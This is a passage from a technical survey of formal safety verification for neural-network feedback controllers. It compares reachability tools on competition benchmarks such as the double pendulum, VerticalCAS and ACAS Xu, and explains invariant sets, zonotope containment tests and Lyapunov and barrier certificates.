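The double pendulum has two hinged links with a motor at each joint. Each of its four states starts in an interval of width 0.3 and must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second, or twenty rounds. CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds, while the other two tools proved the claim by splitting.

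That verdict may reflect CORA's settings more than its domain. CORA proved the navigation task with the standard controller by recursively splitting the initial set, but Sasaki and colleagues do not report any such splitting for the pendulum. Trapiello and colleagues' labelled zonotopes also failed on a double pendulum when the initial set was kept whole, but succeeded when it was split into twenty pieces.

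Both results are consistent with splitting becoming less attractive as the number of uncertain coordinates grows. Halving every uncertain range gives 16 pieces for the double pendulum and 64 for the quadrotor. But the two problems also differ in plant, controller and safety margin, so the results only weakly support this explanation.

The cart results vary greatly although the plant is the same. JuliaReach was the fastest of the three tools with the sigmoid and tanh controllers, which it handled without splitting, but by far the slowest with the ReLU controller. The activation function is only one possible reason. The ReLU claim covers 20 seconds and each coordinate starts in a range of width 0.1, while the other two claims cover 5 seconds and have starting ranges of width 0.02 to 0.03.

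CROWN-Reach proved every claim that CORA proved for the full initial set, and also verified the double pendulum. JuliaReach proved all the claims about continuous plants that CROWN-Reach proved, except those about the quadrotor and the standard navigation controller. CROWN-Reach, which had the widest coverage, combines linear bounds, polynomials and splitting, which weakens the case for relying on any one of them.

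Two other claims are false, so the tools could disprove them without a fine domain. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each disproved the claim about the competition's airplane within seven seconds, although the airplane has twelve states. JuliaReach started from the highest value of every coordinate and found a violation within seven rounds. The three tools also disproved the claim about the double pendulum's "more robust" controller. The controllers' names are misleading, since the claim about the "more robust" one allows a smaller range of states.

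### Cart-pole and spacecraft docking

No tool proved the cart-pole claim in full. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and must bring the cart and pole almost to rest within eight seconds, then keep them there until ten seconds. The full run takes 500 rounds, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. At the end, the cart must be within 0.001 of the centre, although it can start up to 0.1 away. CORA's team cut all four starting ranges to 40 per cent of their width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the initial set's volume, and CORA proved the claim for this smaller set in 227 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high control frequency makes the enclosures grow, just as more frequent re-boxing did for the rotating square.

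A statistical method may cope better with such a long horizon. GoTube, which took part in 2024, encloses the runs with a chosen level of confidence, so even a high-confidence enclosure has a small chance of missing a run. It does not carry approximation errors from one time step to the next, so it avoids the wrapping effect. Its developers say it can handle the cart-pole problem, according to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*.

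In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that falls as the two get closer. For 40 seconds, its speed must satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and seconds. CORA's reachable set exploded, though its simulations looked stable. JuliaReach proved the claim only with the range of starting velocities cut in half.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the limit. The small initial margin may be a second reason. Each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106 metres and each velocity coordinate between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. In the worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 metres per second, less than 2 per cent below the limit of 0.403, so a small enlargement in the first round could cause a false alarm. Halving the velocities reduces the top speed to 0.198, about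 half the limit, which may be why JuliaReach then succeeded.

### How much the times can tell

Every team tuned its own tool for each problem. CORA's developers adjusted its parameters on all the problems to balance precision and time. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from 0.5 on the docking problem to one billionth on the pendulums, and its team also chose the number and position of the cuts. The run times in the tables are for the successful settings and exclude the time the teams spent finding them.

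Differences in parallel processing also distort the comparison. JuliaReach analysed its 240 cart pieces one after another, although the runs are independent. Each piece took about 0.27 seconds, so analysing them in parallel on 64 cores would have taken little more than a second. If JuliaReach also ran its pendulum pieces in sequence, it used 825 seconds of one core. CROWN-Reach divides its work among processors, and if it kept all 64 cores busy for its 67 seconds, it used about 4,300 core-seconds. JuliaReach may therefore have needed less computation on the double pendulum, even though it took twelve times as long.

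The tools' programming languages also differ in speed. CORA runs in MATLAB, JuliaReach in Julia, and immrax in JAX, a Python framework that compiles numerical code. CROWN-Reach and immrax can use graphics processors, but the server's specification lists none.

The 2025 results give an idea of how much code affects running time, because the problems and the hardware stayed the same. JuliaReach's developers had rewritten its Taylor model libraries, and its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on the cart with the ReLU controller and from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum. The domain did not change, so a twofold or threefold difference between tools is weak evidence about their domains. The hundredfold gap on the quadrotor is harder to explain by differences in code.

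Immrax proved the cruise-control claim in 0.12 seconds, using boxes with linear bounds, and the two smooth cart claims in about 0.04 seconds each, using polytopes. It was faster than any other tool, but it treats every controller as acting continuously, so its times are for different control loops from the ones the other tools verified.

On the single pendulum, this difference changes the result. The pendulum must swing from an angle of up to 1.175 radians to below 1 radian within half a second. The other three tools proved this for the controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. When the controller acts continuously, a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set misses the deadline, so immrax correctly reported a violation. The claim was already borderline in 2020, when the starting angles went up to 1.2 radians. In that year's competition report, Johnson and colleagues describe a violation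 at exactly half a second, which the tool OVERT found in a discrete-time version of the problem.

### Star sets in the 2025 competition

Star sets were last tested in 2025, in the tool NNV, on the same problems and server. NNV proved the cruise-control claim in 27 seconds and CORA in 3.1 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Both tools are written in MATLAB, so the language does not explain this gap. NNV also proved all three cart claims. It could neither prove nor disprove the claims about the car, the double pendulum or the quadrotor, because its enclosures were too large.

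The number of pieces shows how much precision NNV lost. For the single pendulum, with only two states, NNV's team cut the initial set into 1,400 pieces, while JuliaReach used 12 and CORA's team reported no splitting. NNV needed 384 pieces for the cart's sigmoid controller and 768 for the one with a tanh output, and JuliaReach handled both without splitting. But for the ReLU controller, NNV's team reported no splitting and JuliaReach used 240 pieces.

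Star sets are at least as precise as zonotopes on the network, so the loss of precision in these results may occur in the plant. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, followed NNV's documented procedure on a small rover. NNV bounded the controller with star sets, propagated the plant with CORA's zonotopes, and enclosed the result in a box at every step, which brings back the wrapping effect.

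Lin and colleagues compared NNV with their own method, which divides the state space into a grid instead of storing a shape. For each grid point, it computes how close the worst run from there comes to a collision. NNV's sets of potentially unsafe starting states had 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of the grid method's, and the ratio grew with the horizon. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. The comparison covered only one plant, which had three state variables. A grid with a hundred values per coordinate has a million points in three dimensions but 10²⁴ in the quadrotor's twelve, so the method is not a general replacement for set propagation.

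### VerticalCAS and the pilot

VerticalCAS, one of the competition problems, depends more on the assumptions about the pilot than on the abstract domain. It is an experimental system that advises a pilot to climb, descend or keep level when another aircraft approaches. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) introduced it in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*. The system has nine small ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Every second, the network for the previous advisory scores the nine possible new ones, and the system issues the one with the highest score.

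An advisory does not always fully determine the aircraft's motion. In Julian and Kochenderfer's model, four of the nine advisories let the pilot accelerate vertically by any amount between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the all-clear allows up to g/8 in either direction. Elena Botoeva's competition problem replaced each interval with three evenly spaced values. *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, which the user ttj posted on the competition's forum, requires the claim to hold "in all possible evolutions of the system". Tools that cannot follow all three values may use only one at each step, either the middle value or the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

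In the benchmark, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The pilot's aircraft is already descending at one of four speeds. Simple mechanics is enough to predict the verdicts. An aircraft that descends at speed v and slows at a constant rate a drops another v²/(2a) before it levels off. If the other aircraft is 129 feet below, the pilot's aircraft must drop less than 29 feet. The table covers the case where the network immediately orders the pilot to stop descending.

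| Initial descent (ft/s) | Drop at g/4 (ft) | Verdict, worst pilot | Drop at 7g/24 (ft) | Verdict, middle pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 23.6 | safe | 20.2 | safe |
| 22.5 | 31.4 | unsafe | 27.0 | safe |
| 25.5 | 40.4 | unsafe | 34.6 | unsafe |
| 28.5 | 50.4 | unsafe | 43.2 | unsafe |

CORA and CROWN-Reach produced these same verdicts in 2026, as NNV had in 2025. JuliaReach analysed only the middle pilot and produced the same verdict for it. At a descent of 22.5 feet per second, whether the system is safe depends only on the pilot model, so a more precise domain would not change the answer.

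Even the proof for the worst pilot does not establish the original claim. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest at one moment may not lead to the worst outcome, since a different acceleration could cause the networks to issue different advice later. Three choices in each of ten rounds give at most 59,049 sequences. JuliaReach took about 0.02 seconds for its slowest case, so checking every sequence for one initial speed might take twenty minutes, but this would still cover only three values from each interval.

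Real pilots may also respond late or already be accelerating in the wrong direction, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out. A one-second delay would make even the slowest descent in the table unsafe. The aircraft would use 19.5 of its 29 feet before reacting, and would then need another 17.7 feet to level off, even at g/3.

### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

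The usual claims about ACAS Xu are open-loop, such as that the network commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Proving such claims does not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because avoidance also depends on how the aircraft move and on the networks' later advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the aircraft avoid each other across the whole operating range.

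The analysis uses three favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The networks choose one of five commands every second. Once the command is fixed, the motion over that second is linear, so star sets can represent it exactly.

Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the network. All the states in one grid cell then produce the same command, so the verifier only has to run the network once per cell instead of enclosing its outputs. This works for networks of any size or type, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

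To limit that number, the analysis starts from collisions and works backwards. It divides all near-collision states, those with less than 500 feet between the aircraft, into small star sets. For each set, it computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then keeps only the grid cells in which the network would have given the command that led to the collision, and repeats the step. If no earlier states remain, that collision cannot happen. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a dangerous encounter from start to finish.

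The search found such encounters within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding, and the original networks failed as well. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, which describe the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

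Simulation found far fewer of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters with a constant altitude difference and 150 million with a changing one. The first group produced about 17 failures per 1.5 million runs, and the second about 0.07. The backward search found a failure with an aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, but every failure in the second group involved one flying slower than 343, so a designer who relied on the simulations might have wrongly concluded that fast aircraft were safe.

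For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the method proved safety in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof covers the system with rounding, and Bak and Tran state that it does not apply to the original networks. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to install the rounding step in the aircraft, which usually reduces performance slightly.

The backward search also compares well with an earlier forward analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system. With both aircraft at fixed speeds, the forward analysis took 227 processor hours and used 74 million pieces. Bak and Tran proved their larger networks safe at the same speeds in 61 seconds, or at most 2.2 processor hours. Their analysis assumed no sensor errors or pilot delays, whereas the forward method can include both. Still, the gain is large enough to suggest that the direction of the analysis and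 a small change to the controller can matter more than the choice of domain.

### What a certificate covers

A proof applies to the equations the verifier analysed, and small changes to those equations can matter. The cart with the rotating weight is nearly a frictionless oscillator,

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁,

apart from a coupling force of at most 0.1. The simplest discrete version, forward Euler, adds the current rate of change times the time step. With a step of one second, it multiplies the oscillator's distance from the origin by √2 every time, or by about a thousand over the 20-second claim. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the factor over 20 seconds is still 2.7. OVERT handles only discrete-time plants, and its team found in 2020 that the cart's controller was unstable with the one-second step. They chose the shorter step instead, and Johnson and colleagues warn that the results may not hold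 for the continuous cart.

How a team models disturbances can also narrow its proof. The car in the competition has a small bounded error in its acceleration. JuliaReach's team modelled this error as an unknown constant, so their proof covers only errors that stay constant during the drive.

People can also make mistakes when they enter a model into a tool. In 2020, NNV's team reported that VerticalCAS was unsafe for all four initial speeds under both pilot strategies. In 2025, the same tool proved three of those eight cases safe, as did its competitors. The starting states and the safety condition had not changed, so the discrepancy probably came from the tool or from how its team had encoded the problem. Running several independent tools on the same problem helps expose such errors.

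A fixed horizon may end before the dangerous moment. The VerticalCAS problem starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and covers only ten seconds, so a "safe" verdict leaves out the last 15 seconds. An "unsafe" verdict means the aircraft come too close in altitude while still far apart horizontally, which is not yet a near-collision. Most competition claims cover only a few seconds, but cars and power systems run for much longer. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) accordingly describes closed-loop set propagation as useful for safety over a bounded time.

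Checking only at certain moments can also miss collisions within the horizon. Bak and Tran test for collisions once a second, but two aircraft approaching each other at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second. The analysis would detect many such encounters from a slightly different starting position, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the initial sets could extend the analysis to continuous time.

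Rounding errors affect both proofs and counterexamples. CORA and JuliaReach check each violating run with a set-based analysis before reporting it, since an ordinary simulation might cross the limit only because of numerical error. Bak and Tran avoid one source of error by running the network itself instead of computing bounds on it. But their proof would then apply to the aircraft only if its computer rounded the same way as the one that ran the proof.

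The competition controllers receive the exact state of the plant, whereas a real controller has to estimate it from sensors. Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The proof allows the estimation errors to take any values within given bounds, which Lin and colleagues set from errors on test images. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds when the bounds cover 99.68 per cent of those errors. When the bounds covered 99.7 per cent, the aircraft left the runway in the worst case, but changing the steering gains made it safe again. The test images came from a flight simulator, so the proof applies to a real runway only if the network's errors there stay within the same bounds.

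## Safety without a time limit: when one set must be shown to lie inside another

The proof for the taxiing aircraft covers 20 seconds, and the aircraft could still leave the runway in the twenty-first. A longer horizon only postpones the problem. An invariant set removes the limit. A set S is invariant if every run that starts in S is in S again after one round:

f(S) ⊆ S.

The next round then also starts in S, so the same argument applies to every later round. If S contains all the starting states and no forbidden ones, the loop is safe for unlimited time in the model, even though the verifier has analysed only one round.

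In the running example, the zonotope took [−1, 1] to [−0.75, 0.75], which proves that |x| never exceeds 1. If a disturbance may also shift the state by up to 0.1 each round, the smallest invariant interval has half-width 0.2. To prove an interval of half-width r invariant with a zonotope, we need 0.75r + 0.1 ≤ r, so r must be at least 0.4. With an unsplit box, the condition is 1.5r + 0.1 ≤ r, which no positive r satisfies.

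The verifier may also check inclusion after several rounds. If the enclosure after k rounds lies inside the starting set, every run returns to that set every k rounds and stays within the computed enclosures in between. For example, the two-coordinate version of the loop turns the state by 45 degrees each round. From a square of half-width 1, the zonotope reaches 1.06 after one round, so the inclusion fails, but it reaches only 0.75 after two. Both coordinates therefore stay within 1.06 for ever. Starting from a regular octagon with its sides at distance 1 from the centre makes the second round unnecessary, because the next enclosure extends at most 0.85 towards any side.

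### What the inclusion test costs

An invariance proof has to show that one whole set lies inside another, whereas a finite-horizon proof needs little more than the ranges of a few quantities. The amount of computation needed to check containment depends mostly on how the program stores the outer set.

| Outer set | Inner set | Exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Zonotope or box | Two comparisons per coordinate |
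| Octagon | Octagon | Comparison of up to 2n² bounds |
| Polyhedron given by inequalities | Zonotope | One sum per inequality |
| Polyhedron given by inequalities | Polyhedron given by inequalities | One linear program per inequality |
| Polyhedron given by its corners | Polyhedron given by inequalities | co-NP-complete |
| Zonotope | Zonotope, even a cube | co-NP-complete |

Containment is easy to test when inequalities describe the outer set, because a verifier can check them one at a time. For each inequality a · x ≤ b, it computes the maximum of a · x over the inner set and compares it with b. If the inner set is a zonotope with centre c and generators gⱼ, the maximum is a · c + Σ|a · gⱼ|. If the inner set is a polyhedron, a linear program finds the maximum. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) also combines these linear programs into a larger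 one, which an engineer can use as a constraint when searching for a controller.

A zonotope stores generators instead of inequalities, and converting between the two forms is practical only in low dimensions. With m generators in n dimensions, a zonotope has up to 2·C(m, n − 1) faces, where C(m, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the m generators. For 200 generators, that is 400 faces in two dimensions and about five billion in the quadcopter's six. A single point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one disproves containment, and one linear program can check such a point. But Kulmburg and Althoff prove in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that no polynomial-time algorithm can always confirm that no such point exists, unless P = NP. They also give an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the dimension is fixed.

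### A faster test and what it misses

Sadraddini and Tedrake's test for zonotopes is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose both sets have the same centre. The program writes each inner generator as a weighted sum of the outer generators hᵢ,

gⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ hᵢ,

and adds up the absolute weights |xᵢⱼ| on each outer generator. If no total exceeds 1, every point of the inner set is a permitted combination of outer generators, so the inclusion holds. A linear program finds the weights with the smallest maximum total. If the centres differ, the program treats the difference as one more inner generator.

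The test can fail even when one set does lie inside the other. Take the zonotope in three dimensions with generators (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). A cube of half-width 2 fits inside it exactly, but the test returns 1.5 and confirms only cubes of half-width up to 4/3, because it requires the outer coefficients to be linear functions of the inner ones. No linear function can give the first coefficient the values it needs at the corners of the larger cube, which are 1 where at least two of the three coordinates are positive and −1 elsewhere.

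*Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) shows that the test overestimates the factor by which the outer set must be enlarged to contain the inner one by at most √m, where m is the number of generators of the inner set. A computed factor above √m therefore disproves the inclusion, while one between 1 and √m is inconclusive. With 200 generators, √m is about 14, but the overestimate is usually much smaller in practice. The test is exact if the outer set is a parallelotope, a tilted and stretched box with as many generators as dimensions.

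Random sampling gives a better guarantee. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) reduces the worst-case factor to order √(d/log d), where d is the dimension, regardless of the number of generators. But its algorithm has a small chance of reporting an inclusion that does not hold. Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, also propose random tests that confirm an inclusion only with a certain probability. Such tests can quickly rule out candidates, but a safety proof needs a deterministic test.

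Star sets have the same difficulty as zonotopes, because they too are linear images of a polyhedron. Linear bounds do too, unless the verifier first encloses the sets they describe in boxes. These bounds relate outputs to inputs, so the verifier must eliminate the inputs before it can compare two sets of outputs directly.

Rich domains can still be used here, because the engineer chooses the outer set and can keep it simple. The verifier can start from a box or a polyhedron with few faces, propagate a zonotope or a polynomial through the round, and check that the result lies inside the starting set. But some stable loops have no simple invariant set. For example, if each round rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a fifth, no axis-aligned box is invariant over one round, even with exact arithmetic.

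### Joins and widening

Program analysers usually handle loops of unknown length with Kleene iteration, which keeps one shape for all the rounds so far. After each round, the analyser replaces this shape with a join, a shape that contains both the old one and the new one. When a round adds nothing, the shape is invariant.

The process may never stop. Suppose x starts between 0.5 and 1 in the running example. The first round gives [0.25, 0.5], and joining this with the starting interval gives [0.25, 1]. The next join is [0.125, 1], and the lower bound keeps halving forever. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced widening to make such sequences end. The simplest version replaces any bound that is still moving with infinity, which here removes the lower bound. A widening with 0 among its preset thresholds would lower the bound to 0 instead, and one more round would confirm that [0, 1] is invariant.

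Widening works well for counters and array indices, where a missing bound often does no harm or a later test in the program restores it. For a controller, the join itself is often too coarse. If a robot drives around an obstacle, a convex shape that contains the robot's positions before, during and after the turn may well contain the obstacle too, even if the robot follows a single known path. The k-round argument avoids this because it keeps the enclosures separate and requires only that the last one lie inside the first.

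### Fixpoints without joins

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, also dropped the join, for a different kind of loop. Their networks apply one layer repeatedly until the values settle at a fixpoint, a point that the layer maps to itself. Only the settled values affect the output, so an enclosure of all the intermediate values is needlessly large. Their tool, Craft, applies the abstract layer repeatedly without joins until the new set lies inside the previous one. Because the real computation converges to a single fixpoint for each input, this set must contain the fixpoints for all permitted inputs. Craft can then apply further rounds to tighten the set.

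In their small example, both inputs may vary by 0.05. Kleene iteration with zonotopes gives an output range that contains zero, so it cannot prove the classification. The method without joins keeps the whole range positive and proves the classification.

Craft needs an inclusion test in every round, and the linear program is impractical above about 50 dimensions. Müller and colleagues therefore designed the CH-Zonotope, the sum of a parallelotope and a box:

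a + Aν + diag(b)η, with every entry of ν and η between −1 and 1.

The square matrix A must be invertible. To test whether a second set a′ + A′ν′ + diag(b′)η′ lies inside this one, the program checks that every entry of

|A⁻¹A′|1 + |A⁻¹ diag(max(0, |a′ − a| + b′ − b))|1

is at most 1, where 1 is a vector of ones. The first term measures the inner generators in units of the outer ones. The second adds whatever the outer box is too small to absorb. For p dimensions, this takes time of order p³, compared with roughly p⁶ for the linear program. Regular order reduction keeps the number of generators constant.

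Müller and colleagues report that Craft was about a hundred times faster than earlier verifiers for these networks, handled networks about ten times larger, and achieved 25 per cent higher certified accuracy. These results do not transfer directly to control, because Craft encloses only the final values, but a safety proof must also check the states along the way. The fast CH-Zonotope test may also work less well. On the octagon from the rotating loop, it returns 1.81 and fails, while the linear program returns the exact value, 0.85. Each round in Craft's networks ends with a ReLU, whose new errors fit the axis-aligned box, but in this loop the plant rotates those errors before the comparison.

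### Finding an invariant set for a given controller

A failed inclusion test does not show which set to try next. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, search for an invariant set when the controller is fixed, as when a supplier submits it for certification. They observe that α,β-CROWN can check whether one round of the loop maps a box into itself, but strongly nonlinear loops rarely have box-shaped invariant sets.

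Their solution is to change the coordinates. They train an invertible network T that maps the state to new coordinates of the same dimension, and they fix a cube there as the candidate. Training simulates a few rounds from points inside the cube, on its surface and at places an attack finds, and penalises runs that leave a slightly smaller cube. It adjusts T and leaves the controller and the cube alone. α,β-CROWN then checks that the transformed round,

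z ↦ T(f(T⁻¹(z))),

maps the cube into itself. If it does, the corresponding curved set of original states is invariant. The expensive comparison of curved sets has become a comparison of boxes, although the verifier now has to bound T and its inverse along with the controller.

The method found an invariant set for each of the 45 systems that Song and colleagues tried. They also adapted a method that normally trains the controller as well, and it found none, but it was designed for a different problem. To finish the safety proof, the engineer must still check that the set contains the required starting states and avoids the forbidden ones. The set also covers only the moments of measurement, so the engineer must enlarge it by a bound on how far the system can move between them.

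A related question is whether some permitted action can keep the system safe, regardless of the learned controller's output. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) gives inner and outer approximations of the largest set of states for which this is possible, for systems whose plant model is partly a neural network. It uses intervals and divides the possible actions into finitely many regions, so it has to test only one action from each.

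### From zonotopes to machine-checked proofs

An invariance proof covers unlimited time, so the consequences of an error in the verifier would have no time limit either. Most reachability tools are large, formally unverified programs that use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses such a tool to find the invariant set and a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to check it.

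Their zonotope contains pairs of states and permitted actions, which they call a control envelope. The proof has to show that the actions stay within the actuator's limits, that the state stays safe throughout each control period, and that some permitted action is available again when the period ends. They derive safety for unlimited time from these conditions within the prover's logic. Any controller, including a neural network, is then safe in the model as long as each action it takes lies in the envelope.

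The prover can check an inclusion proof but cannot search for one efficiently, so a numerical solver supplies the weights from Sadraddini and Tedrake's test as a witness. Rounding introduces a tiny error into the equality gⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ hᵢ, which the weights must satisfy to reproduce the inner generators. Solving in exact fractions would be orders of magnitude slower, so Hellwig and colleagues allow an error of up to ε and require the totals of the weights to stay below 1 by a margin proportional to ε. They prove in the prover's logic that this relaxed condition still implies the inclusion.

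Hellwig and colleagues applied the pipeline to two plants with two states each: a 1-kilogram mass pushed along a line, with position and speed limited to 1 metre and 1 metre per second, and a model of a jet engine. Both had control periods of 0.1 time units. They proved the Taylor models of the motion in KeYmaera X but checked the inclusions by looking at plots, although their theorem would allow a formal proof. For the moving mass, the proven error bounds are about one millionth per second, while the model allows disturbances of up to 0.1 in the rates of change, so the Taylor model appears to leave the disturbances out. The theorems are a sound basis for machine-checked proofs, but neither case study includes a complete one.

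### One inequality instead of a chain of sets

Certificate functions avoid comparing shapes altogether. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, that falls in every round:

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x).

A barrier function B is at most 0 at the starting states and positive at the forbidden ones, and no round takes a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0. The set where B ≤ 0 is therefore invariant. It can have any shape B can describe, including curved and disconnected ones.

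The verifier checks such a condition separately on each piece of a region and never passes an enclosure on to the next round, so errors cannot accumulate over time. Disturbances are easier to handle for the same reason. With two wind components, the quadcopter's fifty-round analysis had 106 inputs, but a certificate has to cover only one round, which has eight inputs.

The running example shows how much this helps a coarse domain. Let V(x) = |x|. On a piece [a, a + h] to the right of zero, a box bounds the next state by 0.5a + h, so V must fall if h is less than 0.5a. Twelve pieces on each side of zero are enough to prove this for every |x| between 0.01 and 1. Splitting only at the start took 1,663 boxes to prove a limit of 2 over twenty rounds. Linear bounds need only one piece on each side, because the two occurrences of x cancel. A richer domain still saves work, but boxes no longer fail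 as the horizon grows.

Both sides of the inequality are equal at the equilibrium, so pieces close to it would have to become ever smaller. Li and colleagues handle this with a tolerance. In their example, α,β-CROWN checks that

V(next x) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 10⁻⁶

throughout a box. V(next x) is then less than 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶, so V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ or below. This proves that runs come very close to the equilibrium, though not that they converge to it. It also holds only while a run stays in the box, since V can fall even as the state leaves the region that the verifier checked. The engineer therefore has to restrict the claim to a set V ≤ c that lies entirely inside the box.

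Finding the function takes the most work. For simple plants, engineers can use standard formulas, and sum-of-squares programming can search for polynomial certificates, but neither suits a general neural controller. Li and colleagues describe training the certificate as a second network alongside the controller. In one version, the program searches for states that violate the inequality, adds them to the training data and retrains until verification succeeds. If the controller is fixed, only the certificate can change, and a suitable one may be hard to find or may not exist for the chosen region.

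The verifier also has to cover the whole region, including states that no run from the initial set would visit. One of the quadrotor stability proofs described earlier needed more than a billion pieces. A failure is also harder to interpret, because the counterexample may only be a state where V rises, and the run from that state may be safe.
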